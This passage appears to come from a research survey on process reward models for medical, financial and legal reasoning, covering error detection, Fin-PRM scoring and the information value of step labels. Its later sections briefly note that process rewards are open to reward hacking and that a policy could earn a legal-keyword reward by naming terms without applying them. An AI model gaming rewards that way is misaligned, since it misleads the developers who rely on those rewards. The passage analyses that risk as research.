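Med-PRM and QwQ-32B find many errors because they reject so many steps. QwQ-32B accepted only 16% of the correct steps, so using it as a reward would penalise nearly everything the policy wrote. Newer general models may score higher.

Training on 6,870 other questions made a small model the best in the test. Some of its lead probably comes from learning what the inserted errors look like, since the same process produced the training and test chains. But its score on a benchmark of errors in mathematical reasoning also rose from 10.8 to 55.3 without any training on mathematics, so it learned something more general too. Physician review improved the training data, reducing the share of fully correct chains with false alarms from 5.6% to 2.1%.

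The trained model found 97.5% of the steps with altered numbers but only 68.8% of those with a missing safety check and 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite. Omissions are hard to detect because the remaining text can all be true. More training examples of missing safety checks raised detection by about 20 percentage points, so adding such examples may be a good use of expert time.

Finding inserted errors also didn't make the model good at choosing answers. When it picked the best of 64 answers by itself, its choice did worse than the most common answer in five of six tests. Weighting the vote among answers by its scores helped in all six, but by at most 1.1 points.

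### Finance, law and steps with fixed rules

In *Fin-PRM*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on 3,000 reasoning chains for Chinese financial exam questions. Each step received three scores between 0 and 1: the share of eight completions that reached the correct answer, an LLM judge's rating of the reasoning, and an accuracy score based partly on facts from expert explanations. The method combines the scores, giving the highest the most weight, and marks the step as correct if the result exceeds 0.5. A step with a factual error can therefore be marked correct. For example, if all eight completions reach the correct answer, a step with a reasoning score of 0.3 and an accuracy score of 0 gets 0.62 and passes.

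Fin-PRM scores a whole answer by adding the average step score to a separate score for the whole chain. GRPO with a mixture of this score and the answer checker's reward reached 70.5% accuracy on the exam, 3.3 points more than with the checker's reward alone. A process reward model for mathematics made the policy worse late in training, so step scores from another field can be harmful. The test measured only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the policy's reasoning became sounder.

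Legal researchers have mostly rewarded parts of the reasoning without training a model to score every step. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) adds a reward for identifying facts that affect the sentence, such as the amount at stake and the defendant's attitude, because a correct prediction can rest on wrong reasoning. *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) covers calculations such as compensation for a work injury. It rewards correct results and legal keywords, and avoids step labels because they are expensive and prone to error. A policy could earn the keyword reward by naming the right terms without applying them.

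In some fields, a program can check the steps as well as the answer. *Beyond Outcome Verification* applies this to judging the risk of bias in medical studies, where guidelines set out the criteria and how they lead to a verdict. Rewarding each step that follows the rules gave an F1 score 6.5% higher than rewarding only the final verdict. The same approach may work for tax calculations and building codes, wherever the rules are explicit enough to program.

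### More signal per answer, more work per label

A right-or-wrong label on a whole answer carries at most one bit of information. Marking the first wrong step in a ten-step answer has 11 possible results, including "no error", so it can carry up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Step labels are therefore an efficient use of expert time only if they take less than about 3.5 times as long as whole-answer labels. The actual ratio depends on where mistakes tend to occur. If nearly all of them are in the final step, marking their position adds little information. An answer checker needs no expert time for each new answer.

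Step scores help most when correct answers are rare. If the policy gets a question right 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one, and GRPO learns nothing from the answer checker on those groups. A process reward model can still favour the answer that went wrong latest. But *VeriGate* (2026) warns that process rewards, like other learned rewards, are open to reward hacking, while a trustworthy answer checker is hard to exploit. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) mentions a compromise from programming: the reward for good reasoning counts only if the final program is correct. In medicine, this would rank a correct diagnosis reached by sound reasoning above a correct one based on an invented test result, but it would give no credit for sound reasoning that ended in the wrong diagnosis.

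Developers can also try to train a model to check steps using only labels on whole chains of reasoning. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to search the medical literature and judge whether a chain is correct, with no expert labels on individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this can work, but only if the outcome depends closely on whether the steps are right. Multiple-choice medical questions often don't meet that condition, because a model can choose the correct option after faulty reasoning.

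Answer checkers also influence which skills a policy learns, because a project can train only on questions with checkable answers. A hospital might have thousands of dose calculations and exam questions, but no reference answer for explaining to a man with early prostate cancer that he could choose surgery or monitoring. Training may make the policy better at calculations and exam questions while leaving its explanations unchanged or making them worse.
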